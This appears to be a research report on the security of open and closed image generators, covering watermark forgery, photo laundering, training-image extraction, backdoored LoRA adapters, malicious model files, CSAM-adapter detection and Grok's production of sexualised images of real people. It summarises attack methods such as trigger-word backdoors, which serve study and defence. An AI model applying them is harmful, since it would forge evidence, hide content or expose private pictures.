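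Someone who knows the method can also attack it directly. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that the whole approach has this weakness, including AEROBLADE and its successors. The detector's autoencoder is usually public, so an attacker can use its gradients to search for a faint change to the image that raises the reconstruction error.

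Ricker and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could publish only its autoencoder, so that anyone could check whether a picture came from the model while the more valuable denoiser stayed private. The developer would give up little, and investigators would have the exact decoder they need. But outsiders could also use the published encoder to develop attacks on the model.

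## Can a released model be used to forge evidence of a picture's origin?

Someone with an open-weight model can copy a closed service's semantic watermark onto a picture the service never made. They need one marked picture to copy from, but not the service's model or secret key. The autoencoder of an open-weight model can also make a genuine photograph look generated to many detectors. Several defences published in 2026 make watermark forgery harder, but all of them work less well if the forger has the same model as the service.

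### Who the forgery harms

An image service can use a watermark to check whether it made a picture and which customer asked for it. In an example from Müller and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum, a customer called Alice asks a service for a picture of a diving cat. A forger copies the watermark from her picture onto a photograph of the Moon landing. The service's detector then falsely reports that the photograph is generated and that Alice made it.

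A forger could attach a user's mark to an illegal picture, and the service might close that user's account or report them to the police. A politician could use a forged mark to dismiss an embarrassing photograph as a fake.

The watermark attacks below target semantic watermarks. Google's SynthID works differently, so the results don't carry over to it directly.

### Why another model can recover the mark

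Detectors read semantic watermarks by inverting the image to recover its starting noise, which requires an encoder and a denoiser. Designers of these watermarks therefore assumed that keeping the model private would stop outsiders from recovering and reusing that noise.

But different models often produce similar latents. Müller and colleagues compared several encoders on 100 photographs and found very similar latents from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, an anime version of Stable Diffusion and Common Canvas (a model trained on openly licensed pictures). Common Canvas appears to use Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder unchanged. Similar encoders don't fully explain why forgeries transfer between models, though, because forgeries also transferred easily between Common Canvas and Mitsua Diffusion One, whose autoencoder behaves quite differently.

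The marks also tolerate a lot of error. Gaussian Shading, one of the two marks in the study, hides a 256-bit customer ID in the signs of the starting noise. It repeats each bit 64 times across the 16,384 values of the latent. The detector takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit and identifies a customer if at least about 71% of the bits match. With 100,000 customers, this threshold gives about one false alarm per million unmarked pictures.

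If errors in the signs are independent, the chance that a vote gives the right bit is roughly

Φ(2√n · (p − ½))

where n is the number of copies, p is the share of signs that the detector recovers correctly, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 64 copies, 71% of the votes come out right when p is only about 53%. FLUX.1's latent is four times larger and has room for 256 copies of each bit, so about 52% is enough. The forger's estimate of the noise can therefore be very poor and still carry the mark.

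A service can't prevent forgery by fine-tuning a public model and keeping the result private. Müller and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 anime pictures and used the original model as the forger's proxy. Forgery became less effective at first, but the decline levelled off after about 4,000 training steps, and most forgeries still passed the detector.

### Altering a picture or making a new one

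The researchers tested two kinds of forgery, both of which start by using the proxy to estimate the marked picture's starting noise. The first alters an existing picture, and a forger could use it to discredit a genuine photograph. Software searches for a change to the existing picture's latent that makes its estimated noise similar to the marked picture's. The second makes a new picture by reusing the estimated noise with a different prompt. This needs no search, so it takes a minute or two on a data-centre GPU, compared with about half an hour for an alteration.

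The table gives the percentage of forgeries that the target service's detector accepted, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy. The alterations used the largest search budget, 150 steps. Tree-Ring is the older watermark with a ring pattern.

| Target model | Gaussian Shading, altered | Gaussian Shading, new | Tree-Ring, altered | Tree-Ring, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on anime | 100 | 98.3 | 100 | 89.6 |
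| Stable Diffusion XL | 100 | 99.5 | 99 | 96.8 |
| PixArt-Σ | 96 | 93.4 | 84 | 87.5 |
| FLUX.1 | 95 | 65.6 | 23 | 12.8 |

Each figure for altered pictures comes from 100 attempts, and each figure for new pictures comes from 1,000. Whenever the Gaussian Shading detector accepted a forgery, it also attributed it to the customer whose picture the forger had copied.

FLUX.1 is the hardest target because its autoencoder and denoiser differ most from the proxy's. Tree-Ring's signal also occupies only a sixteenth of FLUX.1's larger latent, compared with a quarter of the other models' latents. Gaussian Shading uses the whole latent, so it gains extra copies of each bit on FLUX.1. The denoiser probably matters too, since PixArt-Σ was harder to attack than Stable Diffusion XL despite having a similar autoencoder.

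Tree-Ring's 23% is still a poor result for a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A forger can also try again. Making new FLUX.1 pictures with three different prompts and keeping the best result raised the success rate against Tree-Ring from 12.8% to 35%. An older attack averages thousands of marked pictures to extract a shared pattern. With 5,000 pictures, it forged the Tree-Ring watermark on FLUX.1 90% of the time, but it failed completely against Gaussian Shading, which uses a fresh key for every picture if the service sets it up correctly.

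Someone who has the original could easily see the alterations, but a person who sees only the forgery might not notice them. With the largest number of search steps, the PSNR between the original and the forgery was about 20 decibels, so a typical colour value changed by about 25 out of 255. Much of this difference comes from slightly shifted edges. Against Stable Diffusion XL, 20 search steps were enough to forge Gaussian Shading in 99% of cases, at about 23 decibels. On FLUX.1, the same number of steps was enough in only 26%.

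Müller and colleagues also found that a detector strict enough to reject the forgeries would reject many genuine marks, because forgeries scored about as well as marked pictures that had been through ordinary processing, such as compression or added noise.

### An attack that needs only an encoder

The attack in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) does not use the proxy's denoiser. It relies on the same noise being able to produce many different pictures, since the prompt also affects the result. The detector inverts all of them with an empty prompt, so each mark should correspond to a region of latents that the detector will accept.

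In one experiment, researchers generated 1,000 pictures with the same mark and 1,000 without it. A linear classifier separated the latents of the two groups perfectly. Moving an unmarked latent towards the marked group was enough to make the detector accept it as marked.

The attack needs only one watermarked picture. The attacker makes a faint change to a photograph so that its latent moves closer to the watermarked picture's latent. PhotoGuard's encoder version uses much the same method to protect a photograph, but with a different target. The attacker can use an encoder other than the service's own, as long as it was trained on similar pictures.

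Jain and colleagues tested their attack on four watermarks in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. *SemBind* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as needing less computation than Müller and colleagues' method, but as less successful and more damaging to picture quality. The two models have similar, older autoencoders, so the results are weak evidence about models like FLUX.1. The attack would be more worrying for a closed service that used a semantic watermark with a public autoencoder, because the forger would have the exact encoder.

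### How much error a proxy introduces

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, analysed when forgery should succeed. They treat it as a form of lossy compression, in which the marked noise has to pass through a model that distorts it. Under simplifying assumptions, the average squared error D in the forged noise satisfies

D ≥ D_irr + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I_pen))

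where σ² is the variance of the noise and R is the amount of information the forger manages to carry over. I_pen is the information lost because the proxy differs from the target. A more thorough attack can increase R and shrink the last term, but D_irr, the error caused by the difference between the models, remains.

This limit on accuracy doesn't prevent forgery, because the marks tolerate so much error. For Gaussian Shading on FLUX.1, Lee and colleagues measured an error of 0.40 with the target's own inversion and 1.55 when Stable Diffusion 2.1 served as the proxy. Two unrelated noise arrays would differ by 2. If the recovered noise has its normal variance, the share of correct signs is

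½ + arcsin(1 − D/2) / π

which gives about 80% for the target's own inversion and 57% for the proxy. The second figure is low, but it is still above the 52% that Gaussian Shading needs in a latent of that size.

How well a mark resists a very different proxy depends on its design. Lee and colleagues altered photographs using Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy, with a limit of 100 steps. Against FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, they forged Gaussian Shading and TAG, two marks that spread bits across the noise, in 79% to 94% of cases. They forged RingID, HSTR and HSQR, which place a pattern in the noise's Fourier transform, in at most 4%. But the same attack forged RingID every time on Stable Diffusion XL, so a service that relies on this resistance assumes that no open-weight model similar to its own will appear.

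The extra error also gives the service a way to recognise forgeries. Besides checking the message, it can compare the recovered noise with the noise it originally used. Lee and colleagues tested this on new pictures by measuring the angle between the two arrays, with two proxies, five target models and six marks. The AUC, the chance that a genuine picture scores better than a forged one, was between 0.91 and 1. The AUC was usually lower when the proxy and target were the same model.

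This check requires the original noise, so the service must store it or be able to regenerate it for each picture. Heavy damage to a genuine picture, such as strong added noise, can also make it look more like a forgery.

### Tying the mark to the content

Zhang and colleagues designed SemBind to make a mark fail when someone moves it to a picture of something else. The service works in four steps:

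1. It generates an ordinary, unmarked picture from the customer's prompt.
2. A private network turns that picture into a 1,024-bit code. Pictures from the same prompt should have similar codes, and pictures from different prompts should have unrelated ones.
3. The service uses the code to decide which numbers in the marked starting noise should change sign.
4. It generates the customer's picture from the altered noise.

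To check a picture, the detector computes the picture's code and reverses the sign changes. If the content differs from the original, the code differs too, so the detector reverses the wrong signs and scrambles the mark.

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the target and either the same model or Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the proxy. The table shows the percentage of forgeries that the detector accepted without and with SemBind. The marked pictures came from prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, and alterations were limited to 150 steps.

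| Mark | Altered photograph, same model as proxy | New picture, same model as proxy | New picture, Stable Diffusion 1.5 as proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 100 → 2 | 99 → 54 | 100 → 48 |
| Gaussian Shading | 100 → 7 | 100 → 60 | 100 → 56 |
| PRC | 100 → 25 | 95 → 51 | 94 → 12 |
| Gaussian Shading++ | 100 → 49 | 91 → 43 | 69 → 15 |

SemBind protects genuine photographs well when the mark is Tree-Ring or Gaussian Shading, but it is much less effective against new pictures. Codes for unrelated user prompts differ in only 42% of their bits on average, so 58% of the signs remain correct, which is more than the roughly 53% that Gaussian Shading needs. With photograph captions as prompts, the codes differed in almost half their bits, and the success rate for forging new Gaussian Shading pictures fell to 6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to their training data, 88% of which came from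 captions. More varied data might fix much of the problem.

For PRC and Gaussian Shading++, SemBind changes signs in only half of the noise because these marks tolerate fewer errors. This leaves more of the mark for a forger to reuse. Even with this limit, the detector finds about 5% fewer genuine PRC marks after ordinary distortions such as blur. SemBind also generates an extra picture, which roughly doubles the computation for each request.

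The private network appears hard to copy. Zhang and colleagues trained five versions on the same data with different random starting points, and the versions' codes differed in about half their bits. A more basic limit is that SemBind has to accept pictures with similar content, because the final picture never exactly matches the one used to make the code. A forger may therefore be able to change one detail of a scene in a damaging way and keep a valid mark.

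### Adding a secret to the denoising process

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, instead tie the mark to a secret matrix A. During the later denoising steps, the service replaces each estimate z of the clean latent with

z′ = z − A⁺(Az − y)

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, and y is what A gives for an earlier estimate of the same picture. This is the smallest change that makes Az′ equal y. The detector applies the same kind of constraint during inversion. A forger who doesn't know A can't follow the same path back to the starting noise, so the estimate is worse.

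In the main test, where the forger made new pictures, CSGuard with Gaussian Shading as its underlying mark cut the forger's success rate from 100% to 28%. The detector still found every genuine mark, and the constraint added less than 1% to generation time. Knowing the method or having a close approximation of A hardly helped the forger.

Each reported success rate probably came from only 32 pictures, since all the rates are multiples of 1/32. If so, 28% means nine successful forgeries, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 45%. A stronger constraint almost eliminated forgery in another test, but the detector then stopped finding genuine marks.

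Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that CSGuard is vulnerable to a forger who has exactly the same model as the service. It therefore suits a service with its own private model better than one that runs public weights. SemBind degrades less when the forger has the same model, but it still lets many forgeries through.

How easily PRC marks can be forged depends on the proxy model. Lee and colleagues report that PRC's pseudorandom design makes forgery much harder unless the proxy and target are identical. But Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a very similar encoder, to forge PRC marks from Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 94% of cases, so the proxy evidently doesn't have to be identical.

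### Real photographs that detectors call synthetic

A forger can also make a real photograph pass as generated without adding a watermark. Running the photograph through the model's encoder and decoder adds the decoder's traces. The copy looks almost the same as the original, but many detectors classify it as synthetic. Forensics researchers call this laundering.

The main study is by Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024), in *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*. They tested a detector trained to tell real faces from generated ones on about 1,000 real faces and on copies of them made with four Stable Diffusion autoencoders. The detector classified the great majority of the copies as synthetic, although its training data included no such copies.

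The most serious risk is that someone could pass off photographs of real abuse as AI-generated. Moderators or investigators who trusted the detector might then not look for the victim.

Mandelli and colleagues proposed a two-stage detector. The first network separates untouched photographs from images that have been through a generator's decoder. The second separates laundered photographs from fully generated pictures. In the test, the first network flagged every laundered photograph, along with 5.7% of the untouched ones. The second identified 95% of the laundered photographs and mistook 3% of the fully generated pictures for laundered ones.

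These are good results, but the second network's detection rate fell to 62% when the researchers halved the pictures' size. Some of this loss came from a poorly set threshold, which a platform could adjust. The laundered test pictures were all faces, and the study did not include photographs to which the software had added and then removed a little noise before decoding.

Laundering also makes it harder to identify the camera. Given 28 camera models, an existing method picked the correct one 96% of the time, but only 39% to 57% of the time after laundering. A random choice would be right about 4% of the time, so a useful amount of evidence survives. Mandelli and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic in comparing the result to random guessing.

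Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain why these traces disappear. They treat a photograph as a meaningful signal plus noise from the camera's sensor. The encoder mostly discards the noise because it isn't meaningful, so the decoder can't reproduce it. The copy therefore loses some of the original's finest detail and some of the sensor patterns that can identify a camera.

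They also showed that detectors can rely heavily on this difference. One well-known detector flagged as fake 91% of real photographs that had only been through an autoencoder. Its rate of "fake" verdicts on edited pictures changed by only about one percentage point when the researchers replaced all the generated content with real content.

It is just as easy to make detectors miss AI-generated edits. After editing part of a photograph, Nebioglu and colleagues pasted the original pixels back everywhere else. The generated content stayed the same, but detectors missed most of the edits. Among commercial services, Hive Moderation caught 83% of ordinary edits but only 10% of these, and Sightengine caught 86% and 12%. Many editing programs already restore the original pixels, so people can fool these detectors unintentionally.

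Someone who only removes a blemish may be falsely accused of faking a photograph if the editing program leaves the decoder's traces across the whole image. Pandey warns that such accusations can harm people. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), which presents another detector, recommends that platforms show how confident a result is and let photographers and artists challenge it. It also recommends combining detectors with watermarks or provenance records.

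### Signed records and service logs

A signed provenance record, which a camera or editing program attaches to a picture, documents where the picture came from and how it has changed. C2PA is the best-known standard for these records. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the picture and signs it with a private key, so anyone can check whether the picture or the record has changed since. Public weights don't help a forger fake this record, because nobody can calculate the private key from them.

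A signed record of a picture's origin would help a photographer whose work someone has laundered. The laundered copy may look synthetic, but the photographer can produce the signed original. The record would not help when the photographer wants to hide the picture's origin, since they can leave it out. Most pictures have no signed record, and people can easily remove one, so its absence proves very little. A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that the scene was real, because a camera can photograph an image on a screen.

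The service's logs may be more useful for detecting a forged watermark. If the mark on an abusive picture points to Alice, but her account shows only a request for a diving cat, the service has good reason to suspect a forgery. A semantic watermark can justify investigating an account, but on current evidence it is too easy to forge to be the only grounds for punishing a customer.

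## What can be extracted from a weight file, or hidden in one?

People who have a model's weights can sometimes recover pictures from its training data. Large models reproduce very few of them, but a model fine-tuned on a handful of private pictures can leak a substantial share of them. A weight file can also hide a backdoor, a behaviour that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Researchers can often tell from an adapter's weights what it has learned, without generating a picture, but most of their tests used harmless adapters.

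### Memorised training pictures

Stable Diffusion is far too small to store its whole training set. It has 890 million parameters and learned from 160 million pictures, so there are only five or six parameters for each picture. But it has memorised a few, in the sense that it can produce near-copies of them. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a paper often cited under the name of co-author Nicholas Carlini, found these copies in four steps:

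1. They searched the training set for pictures with many near-duplicates and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated.
2. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in total, from different random noise each time.
3. They looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 pictures were nearly identical. Different noise normally gives different pictures, so this suggested memorisation.
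4. They compared those pictures with the training set.

They counted a generated picture x̂ as a copy of a training picture x if

√(Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / n) ≤ 0.15

where n is the number of colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, they extracted 94 training pictures. Checking by eye raised the total to 109 by their count, or about one for every 3,200 captions. More than half showed a recognisable person as the main subject.

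Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. The search was biased towards such pictures, but a search of the 10,000 most unusual training pictures extracted none. Google's closed model Imagen, which was larger than Stable Diffusion and had trained for longer on less data, did worse. It reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, which each appeared only once. Removing duplicates should therefore reduce memorisation, but can't guarantee that a model has memorised nothing.

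This attack doesn't need the weights, so a customer of a closed service could also run it, although generating 175 million pictures would cost about $1.6 million even at $0.009 each. Later methods are much cheaper. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) matched the earlier attack with several orders of magnitude less computation and also extracted pictures from Midjourney 4, a closed model. It found that even models trained on de-duplicated data can reproduce a picture largely intact.

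Extraction is harder for someone who has only a weight file and knows nothing about the training data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods relied on outside information, such as known captions or access to the training set.

### Testing whether a picture was in the training set

Membership inference tests whether a particular picture was in a model's training set. It reveals less than extraction, because the tester must already have the picture, but the result can still be sensitive. If a hospital publishes a model fine-tuned on scans of patients with one disease, a positive result for someone's scan suggests that they have the disease. An artist could also use a positive result as evidence that a developer trained on their work.

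Someone with the weights can test whether a picture was in the training set by measuring the model's training error on it directly. They add known noise to the picture and measure how far the denoiser's estimate is from that noise. Training reduces this error for pictures in the training set, so an unusually low value suggests that the picture was among them. A customer of a closed service never sees the denoiser's predictions, so they can't calculate this error.

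It is hard to tell when an error is unusually low, because a clear blue sky is easy to denoise whether or not the model was trained on it. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a research collection of tiny pictures, so any given picture was used to train some of the models and not others. The tester can then check which group's errors on that picture are closer to the error of the model under test.

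This method identified 71% of training pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%. At 0.1%, the basic version found only 7%, but averaging the error over several noise samples and a mirrored copy of the picture raised this to 44%. The detection rate at 1% false positives also rose from 7% to nearly 100% as the model's picture quality improved during training.

These results should concern anyone who trains a small model on private data. They are less relevant to large models, because the comparison models are expensive to train. Training 16 models at Stable Diffusion's original price of $600,000 each would cost almost $10 million.

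### Private pictures in small fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models are more exposed because they often learn from only a few pictures, and an attacker can usually download the base model too. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, use the difference between the two. If ε_θ is the base model's noise prediction and ε_θ′ is the fine-tuned model's, their method in its basic form generates pictures with

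ε_θ′ + (w − 1)(ε_θ′ − ε_θ)

where w is greater than 1. This has the same form as the guidance that makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. Here it exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed, which pushes the result towards the new training pictures. The software generates 50 pictures for each training picture, sorts them into groups of similar ones, and keeps the most typical picture from each group.

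The table shows the percentage of training pictures that the method recovered. A network that detects copied pictures scored the similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.7 counted as a close match, and a score above 0.6 counted as a looser one. "Full" means DreamBooth fine-tuning, which changes most of the model's weights.

| Training pictures | Fine-tuning | Close match | Looser match |
|---|---|---|---|
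| 20 artists, 10 pictures each | Full | 6 | 22 |
| 20 artists, 10 pictures each | LoRA | 1 | 5 |
| 30 objects, 4 to 6 pictures each | Full | 25 | 45 |
| 30 objects, 4 to 6 pictures each | LoRA | 4 | 18 |
| Public models on Hugging Face | Full | 13 | 38 |
| Public models on Hugging Face | LoRA | 2 | 11 |

Wu and colleagues summarise their results as extracting about 20% of the training pictures in most cases, but they extracted less from LoRA adapters. Adapters probably leak less because they have far fewer parameters to store detail in. Most people share likenesses as adapters, so the lower figures are more relevant to private photographs. Even so, one recovered holiday photograph can reveal a home or a companion that the person who trained the adapter never meant to publish.

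In the default setup, the researchers also knew the training captions and the number of training pictures, which helped the attack. Uploaders sometimes publish captions, and Wu and colleagues could partly recover them from the weights, but a real attacker might have to guess the number of pictures. Extraction became harder as the training set grew.

Altering the pictures during training offers some protection. In a smaller test on four artists, blanking out patches of each training picture cut the looser matches from 35% to 8%, and random distortions cut them to 3%. But the resulting models produced largely unusable pictures. For now, the safest course is not to share a model trained on pictures that must stay private.

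### Backdoors in shared adapters

Someone who publishes an adapter can use a backdoor against the people who download it, whereas GuardDoor, described earlier, uses one to protect photographs. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built adapters that appeared to do an ordinary job, such as drawing a certain kind of car. When the prompt included a common adjective before the word "car", the model drew a cat, a dog or a plane instead.

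Mixing the unwanted pictures into the training data worked only about 5% of the time. The trigger phrase meant nearly the same as the harmless one, so the two sets of examples pulled the weights in opposite directions. The researchers solved this by training the text encoder to treat the trigger as another name for the hidden subject. The backdoor then worked 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with little effect on ordinary prompts. They also hid violent, sexual and other disturbing content in adapters for six art styles, with success rates between 75% and 88%.

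A person who asks for a car and gets a cat will notice, but the risk is greater when an application shows pictures to customers without checking them. Lyu and colleagues suggest that attackers could insert advertising, political propaganda or extremist material.

Adapters are well suited to spreading backdoors because they are small files that people share widely and combine. When four backdoored object adapters were loaded at once, the backdoors still worked 91.6% of the time, although ordinary pictures matched their prompts less well. Backdoors in style adapters were less durable, and their success rate fell from 81% to 66%.

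Merging can hide where a backdoor came from. If someone adds a backdoored adapter's changes to a base model and saves the result, the backdoor becomes part of the new weights and the adapter's name may disappear. Other people can then fine-tune that model or merge it again. Loading several adapters at full strength has the same effect as adding them all to the weights, so the test with four adapters suggests that a backdoor can survive this kind of merging. Averaging the model with others would probably weaken the backdoor.

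A site could look for this kind of backdoor by comparing how the text encoder represents related common phrases with and without the adapter. A normal adapter only slightly changes the similarity between "car" and "car" with an adjective, while the backdoored one made it collapse. This check might miss a backdoor that works differently. Checking files one at a time isn't enough either. *LoRango* (2026) demonstrates that two adapters that look harmless separately can redirect the output in about 98% of cases when someone loads them together.

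There is little evidence on how common backdoors are. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine et al., 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site. About a fifth had detailed training records, and only 22 of these combined a rare trigger word with extra training pictures that can keep a hidden subject from appearing when the word is absent. Those 22 may be harmless, because many honest uploaders use the same techniques to teach a model a particular person or object. But an attacker could delete or falsify the records, so the survey could also have missed backdoors.

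### Model files that run code

A backdoor in the weights can only affect what the model produces, but malicious code in a model file, a more conventional threat, can steal passwords or take over the computer that opens the file. Many early Stable Diffusion files used pickle, a Python format that stores data along with instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can include commands to run other programs, so just loading a pickle file from a stranger can be dangerous.

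Scanners catch some of these files but miss others. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that had got past the site's scanner. Their creator had deliberately broken the pickle files, but the malicious instructions at the start ran before the loading software reached the error. The company thought the models were probably a proof of concept.

Safetensors, a newer format, largely solves this problem. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and number type of each array, followed by the numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to run. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor, which consists of ordinary numbers, or against a false description in the header. It also doesn't protect users from separate code they install alongside a model, such as an extension for an image-generation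 program.

### Identifying an adapter's subject without generating pictures

Hosting sites rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions, which may be false. Testing an adapter by generating pictures is not an option when the suspected content is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because the test itself may be a crime. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to identify an adapter's subject. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) provided early evidence that adapter weights alone reveal an artistic style. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, February 2026) proposed combining several kinds of evidence from a suspicious model, including its parameters. It left controlled experiments to future work and gave no accuracy figure.

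Africa and colleagues tested a simpler method that looks only at the weights. An adapter adds BA to a weight matrix. In the simplest case, this change has the form

BA = γ w aᵀ

and an input x produces the extra output γ(aᵀx)w. Here a determines which inputs activate the adapter, w is the pattern it adds, and γ is its strength. A real adapter contains several such patterns, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition can rank them by strength. The researchers took the strongest output pattern from each of 16 layers and trained a simple classifier on the combined list of numbers. Changing the trigger word mostly affects a, and rescaling the adapter affects γ, so neither should hide w.

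The researchers used age as a legal stand-in for the content they wanted to detect. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and 657 on unrelated subjects such as birds and textures. The classifier separated the three age groups with an AUC of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier with a high AUC can still be wrong often. Across all seven subject categories the AUC was 0.976, but the classifier's top guess was right only 76% of the time, averaged over the categories.

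When they applied the age classifier to 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, it didn't confidently assign any of them to an age group. In a harder test, they trained 60 adapters to show a particular age group only after a trigger word. The average AUC fell to 0.83, but it was still 0.96 for children. The paper overstates these results by comparing them with a chance level of 0.33, which is the accuracy expected from guessing among three groups, when chance for AUC is 0.5.

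Adding noise to the weights, rescaling them or storing them less precisely hardly affected the classifier. But Africa and colleagues found two evasion techniques that worked moderately well, and withheld the details. They didn't test adapters that change only the text encoder, which is a significant gap because backdoors can work through the text encoder. The largest uncertainty is whether a classifier trained on children's ages would recognise abuse material at all. The classifier could also flag an adapter that a parent had trained on family photographs.

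In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) did test real CSAM adapters, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. Their method, Gaussian probing, loads an adapter into its base model and runs the denoiser on random noise without a prompt. It records the activity inside the network, averages it over many runs and feeds the average to a classifier. The method never decodes an image, but a latent at the end of denoising could be decoded into one, so a site might need legal advice before using it. The weights-only method avoids this legal question because it never runs the model.

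Gaussian probing identified all 126 CSAM adapters: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and 74 for FLUX.1 [dev]. This is the strongest evidence so far that such screening can work, but the samples are small. With only 18 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the true miss rate for that model could be as high as 15%. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against taking the result to mean that detection would be near-perfect in practice.

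False alarms could be a bigger problem. The method wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models but 4.2% for FLUX.1. For FLUX.1, security and computing constraints limited the researchers to four noise samples per adapter instead of 512. The survey by Africa and colleagues included about 43,000 adapters for FLUX models. If nearly all of them are harmless, a 4.2% rate would mean about 1,800 false alarms, and moderators couldn't lawfully check them by generating images. The method also flagged 2% to 4% of adult-content adapters, though some of those flagged may have been trained on abuse material.

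A classifier can also learn differences that are incidental to what it is meant to detect. Among adapters from Civitai, those for adult content tended to have a higher rank and larger weight changes than others. A classifier that used the raw weights relied partly on these differences, and its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 when the researchers rescaled the weights. Gaussian probing was unaffected. On harmless adapters, Africa and colleagues found that their own method was better than Gaussian probing at recognising age but worse at recognising natural scenes, and that combining the two worked better than either alone.

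Moderators have another option when the suspected content is legal to generate, such as an undisclosed likeness of a celebrity. In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) search for words that strongly activate the adapter, which corresponds to looking for a instead of w. They then generate pictures from a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter, and choose the prompt whose pictures are consistent and clearly due to the adapter. In a test with one correct and one incorrect subject for each adapter, the method chose correctly 98% of the time. The reported rates imply that the test covered only about 51 adapters, and it didn't include any whose makers had tried to defeat the search.

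## Do closed models resist the same misuse?

Closed models can resist misuse far better than open-weight models because keeping the weights private gives operators the means to prevent abuse. How well a closed model resists misuse depends on how its operator uses those means. In January 2026, xAI's Grok produced most of the sexualised pictures of real people that reporters requested, while three rival services refused near-identical requests.

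### What closure prevents and what it only hinders

As long as the weights stay private, customers can't change them, compute exact gradients through the model, use it without the operator's knowledge, or keep a version that the operator has withdrawn. Some operators sell fine-tuning, however, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can weaken a closed model's safeguards too. Private weights can also leak. In early 2023, Meta tried to limit its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, but people soon shared copies over file-sharing networks.

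Keeping a model closed makes other kinds of misuse harder but doesn't prevent them. An operator can only block misuse it recognises. Nudity is fairly easy to recognise because a classifier can detect it in the finished picture. A picture of a colleague in swimwear is harder, because neither the prompt nor the picture shows whether the colleague agreed to it. Uploaded photographs raise the same problem, since the service usually doesn't know who is in them. Keeping a model closed also can't stop outsiders from using a similar open-weight model to develop an attack, as watermark forgers do.

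### DALL-E 2's layers of control

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a closed service in April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues list the controls OpenAI reported. OpenAI filtered sexual content out of the training data, had outsiders test the model, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, and checked the generated images. Users had to register with a verified email address and say what they wanted the model for. OpenAI could suspend suspicious accounts, and it kept updating the system as problems came up.

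Several imperfect controls can work well together. Suppose a prompt filter, the model's own training and an image filter each miss 10% of abusive requests. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of abusive requests get past all three. The true figure would be higher because real failures overlap. A cleverly worded prompt, for example, may defeat two controls at once. But someone who runs a model at home can switch off both filters, which leaves only the training to block abusive requests.

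Researchers got some sexual content out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the model to make intimate fakes of particular people on a large scale. This is limited evidence in favour of closed models. From August 2022, anyone who wanted such pictures could use Stable Diffusion instead, so few people may have tried hard to get around DALL-E 2's controls. Those who succeeded also had good reason to keep quiet about it.

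### How people misused Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. It has its own app and website, and it also answers requests on Musk's social network, X. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, reported by the Associated Press in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), all users got access to Grok's image generation and editing features in December 2025. People were soon using the Grok account on X to make sexualised versions of other people's photographs, and the account posted the results publicly.

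Grok produced 7,751 sexualised pictures in one hour at its measured peak, according to a count that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours and found an average of about 6,700 an hour. The five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it covers only pictures that researchers could see, and many "undressing" apps deliver theirs privately.

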